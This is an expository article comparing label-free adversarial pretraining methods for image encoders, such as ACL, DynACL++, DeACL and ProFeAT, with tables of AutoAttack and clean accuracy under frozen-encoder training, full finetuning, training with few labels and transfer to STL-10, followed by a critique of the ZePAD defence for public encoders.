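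The three methods with the largest gaps all train an image's clean and attacked features to match, which ACL and DynACL don't do directly. This could partly explain the large gaps, although ProFeAT does the same and has one of the smallest. The gap can also change within a method, as DeACL's nearly halved when Addepalli and colleagues used their own teacher. After AFF, all the gaps are between three and four points, so whatever makes PGD fail on the frozen encoders goes away with training on attacked, labelled images.

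A small gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy isn't evidence of robustness. An undefended network has almost no gap because PGD already reduces its accuracy to nearly zero. DeACL has a much larger gap than ACL but is more accurate under AutoAttack.

### Full finetuning brings the methods together

The next table compares CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with a frozen encoder and after AFF:

| Pretraining | AutoAttack, SLF | AutoAttack, AFF | Clean, AFF | Reported by |
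|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 46.23% | 48.96% | 80.23% | Luo and colleagues |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 45.02% | 78.51% | Luo and colleagues |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 47.88% | 81.01% | Fan and colleagues |
| ACL | 37.62% | 49.46% | 82.11% | Luo and colleagues |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 49.77% | 83.62% | Fan and colleagues |
| DeACL | 45.31% | 50.39% | 83.95% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 50.54% | 81.84% | Luo and colleagues |
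| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 50.31% | 81.94% | Luo and colleagues |

The label-free methods differ by 20 points with a frozen encoder and by less than six after AFF. Without RoCL, the range after AFF is 1.1 points. (The table leaves out 3SAT's 66.79%.)

The methods converge after AFF because every network gets the same 25 epochs of TRADES training on the same 50,000 labels. The learning rate starts at 0.1, which is high enough to change the weights a lot, so a weak encoder can gain most of the robustness it was missing. AFF adds 19 points to RoCL's AutoAttack score but only four to that of DynACL++, which had less to gain. In the original ACL experiments, which tested with PGD, even SimCLR came within three points of ACL after AFF, although its pretraining uses no attacks.

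AFF is a poor test of the encoder, and Addepalli and colleagues avoid it as a main measure because the result depends so much on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight on robustness. It is a reasonable test for someone who has plenty of labels and wants the best final model, but in Fan and colleagues' timings it took about 57 minutes, while SLF took a little over two.

How much pretraining seems to help under AFF depends on the supervised baseline. ACL led Fan and colleagues' supervised network (46.19%) by 3.1 points but Luo and colleagues' (48.96%) by only half a point, although ACL's own score was nearly the same in both papers.

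### Whether DynACL++ beats supervised training

Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first label-free method to outperform its supervised counterpart, because its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 46.46% and the supervised network's is 46.23%. The difference is 23 images in a test set of 10,000, where sampling error alone is about half a point for each score, so the two are tied. The supervised network is 4.5 points more accurate on clean images.

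The baseline was reasonably strong. Luo and colleagues used settings that earlier research had tuned for supervised adversarial training, and their network scored four points higher under AutoAttack than Fan and colleagues' did. But it used plain PGD training, while DynACL++ finishes with the TRADES loss on pseudo-labels. TRADES with real labels would have been a closer match. Addepalli and colleagues measured 47.60% for it, 1.1 points above DynACL++, although results from different papers may not be directly comparable.

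After AFF, the supervised network reaches 48.96%, which is 2.5 points above DynACL++ with a frozen encoder, but DynACL++ also improves with AFF, to 50.31%. Pretraining therefore seems to improve robust accuracy when both networks get the same labelled training at the end, which is a different claim from saying that it can replace labels.

The claim fails on CIFAR-100, where DynACL++ trails the supervised network by 3.2 points under AutoAttack and 6.7 points on clean images. It also fails with a larger network. Addepalli and colleagues trained DynACL++ on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-34-10 and measured 45.50% robust accuracy, no better than with a ResNet-18, whereas TRADES improved to 51.59%.

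The evidence for ProFeAT is stronger on that larger network, where it beats TRADES by small margins on both datasets. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 (26.81% against 25.72%), and its clean accuracy is higher by 2.1 and 1.2 points, respectively.

All of these results are well below those of the best supervised models. By 2024, the leading CIFAR-10 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard had passed 70% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget. They used residual networks many times the size of a ResNet-18 and trained on tens of millions of extra images generated by diffusion models, so the gap of more than 20 points reflects data and network size as well as labels. BYORL gained several points from 500,000 extra unlabelled images, so label-free methods might also improve a lot with more data.

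### Results with 1% and 10% of the labels

Jiang and colleagues also tested ACL when only some CIFAR-10 images have labels. They used a three-step procedure:

1. Pretrain an encoder on all the images without labels.
2. Finetune a copy of it on the clean labelled images, and use that copy to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Return to the pretrained encoder and run adversarial training on all the images, with real labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

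The original test compared ACL with Selfie pretraining and with UAT++, an earlier method with much the same procedure but no step 1. Luo and colleagues later repeated the test with ACL and DynACL++ and added AutoAttack. With 1% of the labels, each class has about 50 labeled images.

| Pretraining | Reported by | AA, 1% | PGD, 1% | Clean, 1% | AA, 10% | PGD, 10% | Clean, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
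| None (UAT++) | Jiang and colleagues | – | 30.46% | 41.88% | – | 50.43% | 70.79% |
| Selfie | Jiang and colleagues | – | 37.75% | 53.54% | – | 50.37% | 72.16% |
| ACL | Jiang and colleagues | – | 50.67% | 75.66% | – | 51.09% | 76.66% |
| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 45.65% | 50.46% | 74.76% | 45.47% | 50.01% | 75.14% |
| DynACL++ | Luo and colleagues | 46.95% | 51.30% | 76.77% | 48.56% | 53.00% | 78.34% |

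With 10% of the labels, ACL's PGD accuracy is less than a point higher than UAT++'s, but its clean accuracy is six points higher. When the labels are cut from 10% to 1%, UAT++ loses 20 points of PGD accuracy, while ACL loses almost none. In Luo and colleagues' rerun, ACL did very slightly better under AutoAttack with 1% of the labels than with 10%, which must be noise.

The main reason is the quality of the pseudo-labels, since adversarial training on mostly wrong labels can't produce a good classifier. With 1% of the real labels, 86.73% of ACL's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 46.75% for Selfie and 37.67% without pretraining.

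It is less clear whether the attacks during pretraining contributed much. Step 2 needs good clean features, and SimCLR's are at least as good as ACL's. SimCLR pretraining might have given equally accurate pseudo-labels with a seventh of the computation, but Jiang and colleagues didn't include it in this comparison. BYORL's results with few labels have the same weakness. DynACL++ is 1.3 points ahead of ACL under AutoAttack with 1% of the labels and 3.1 points ahead with 10%, so improvements in pretraining carry over to some extent.

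### Transfer from CIFAR to STL-10

In these tests, a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 gets a new classifier for STL-10.

| Pretraining | From CIFAR-10: AA, SLF | Clean, SLF | AA, AFF | From CIFAR-100: AA, SLF | AA, AFF | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 22.26% | 54.70% | 33.10% | 19.54% | 29.18% | Fan and colleagues |
| RoCL | 18.65% | 54.56% | 29.40% | 12.39% | 27.55% | Fan and colleagues |
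| ACL | 25.29% | 55.81% | 32.50% | 21.75% | 28.68% | Fan and colleagues |
| ACL | 25.41% | 56.53% | 32.66% | 21.77% | 28.76% | Xu and colleagues |
| AdvCL | 25.74% | 63.73% | 34.70% | 20.86% | 30.51% | Fan and colleagues |
| DynACL | 28.52% | 52.45% | 35.25% | 23.17% | 31.17% | Xu and colleagues |
| DeACL | 30.71% | 60.10% | – | 16.25% | – | Addepalli and colleagues |
| ProFeAT | 30.95% | 64.30% | – | 20.55% | – | Addepalli and colleagues |

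The two sets of ACL results agree within 0.2 points under AutoAttack, so different groups can reproduce them. Most label-free encoders transfer more robustness than the supervised one. A likely reason is that supervised training keeps the features that separate the original classes and discards others that a new task may need.

However, the supervised row is Fan and colleagues' weaker baseline, and the ProFeAT paper lists the same figures for its ResNet-18. With the wide network and TRADES, the supervised encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 had 30.49% robust accuracy on STL-10, ahead of DeACL and 1.2 points behind ProFeAT. ProFeAT's lead was larger after AFF, where it had 36.04% accuracy under GAMA and 74.12% on clean images, compared with 32.78% and 64.58% for the supervised encoder.

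Pretraining on another dataset is a poor replacement for pretraining on unlabelled images from the target dataset. DynACL scores 28.52% on STL-10 after pretraining on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% after pretraining on STL-10. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly below the 29.21% from supervised training on STL-10's few labelled images.

These scores also depend on how carefully the final classifier is trained. Xu and colleagues repeated the SLF test from CIFAR-10 with AutoLoRa, a tool that sets the learning rate and other finetuning options automatically. DynACL's clean accuracy rose from 52.45% to 58.24% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 28.52% to 29.68%. AIR's advantage under AutoAttack shrank from 1.36 points to 0.07. Xu and colleagues present these results as further support for AIR, but the smaller gap suggests that most of the robustness gain in this test came from the finetuning settings.

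### Defending encoders that already exist

Recent work also tries to protect ordinary public encoders already trained by others. An attacker can download the same encoder and use it to create adversarial images that fool classifiers built on it, without knowing the classifiers' tasks. Gen-AF, a defence from 2024, finetunes the encoder against such attacks. In one case it raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

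*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, a system of three encoders meant to avoid this loss. Two are public encoders, pretrained with different methods, that the defender finetunes on labeled attacked images. The third trains only on the defender's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD weights the classifiers' predictions by confidence. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on ordinary images and the other two on attacked ones, and that one perturbation is unlikely to fool encoders with different weaknesses.

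Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD with encoders from 11 pretraining methods. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 93.34% to 93.57% on CIFAR-10, fell from 82.63% to 82.51% on STL-10, and rose from 66.41% to 94.59% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The term "zero-sacrifice" is therefore roughly accurate on average, but not in every case, since the strongest CIFAR-10 encoder dropped from 96.22% to 92.39%. The SVHN gains probably come from adding an encoder trained on SVHN, which would help whether or not the inputs are attacked.

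The ZePAD paper also reports gains in robust accuracy of up to 73.86 points, but these aren't comparable to the AutoAttack scores in the tables above. ZePAD's attacker works from the public encoder and has no access to the finetuned system, whereas AutoAttack's gradient attacks use the exact network under test, which makes them much harder to defend against. An attacker with full access to ZePAD could look for a perturbation that fools all three encoders at once, or one that makes the wrong encoder confident.
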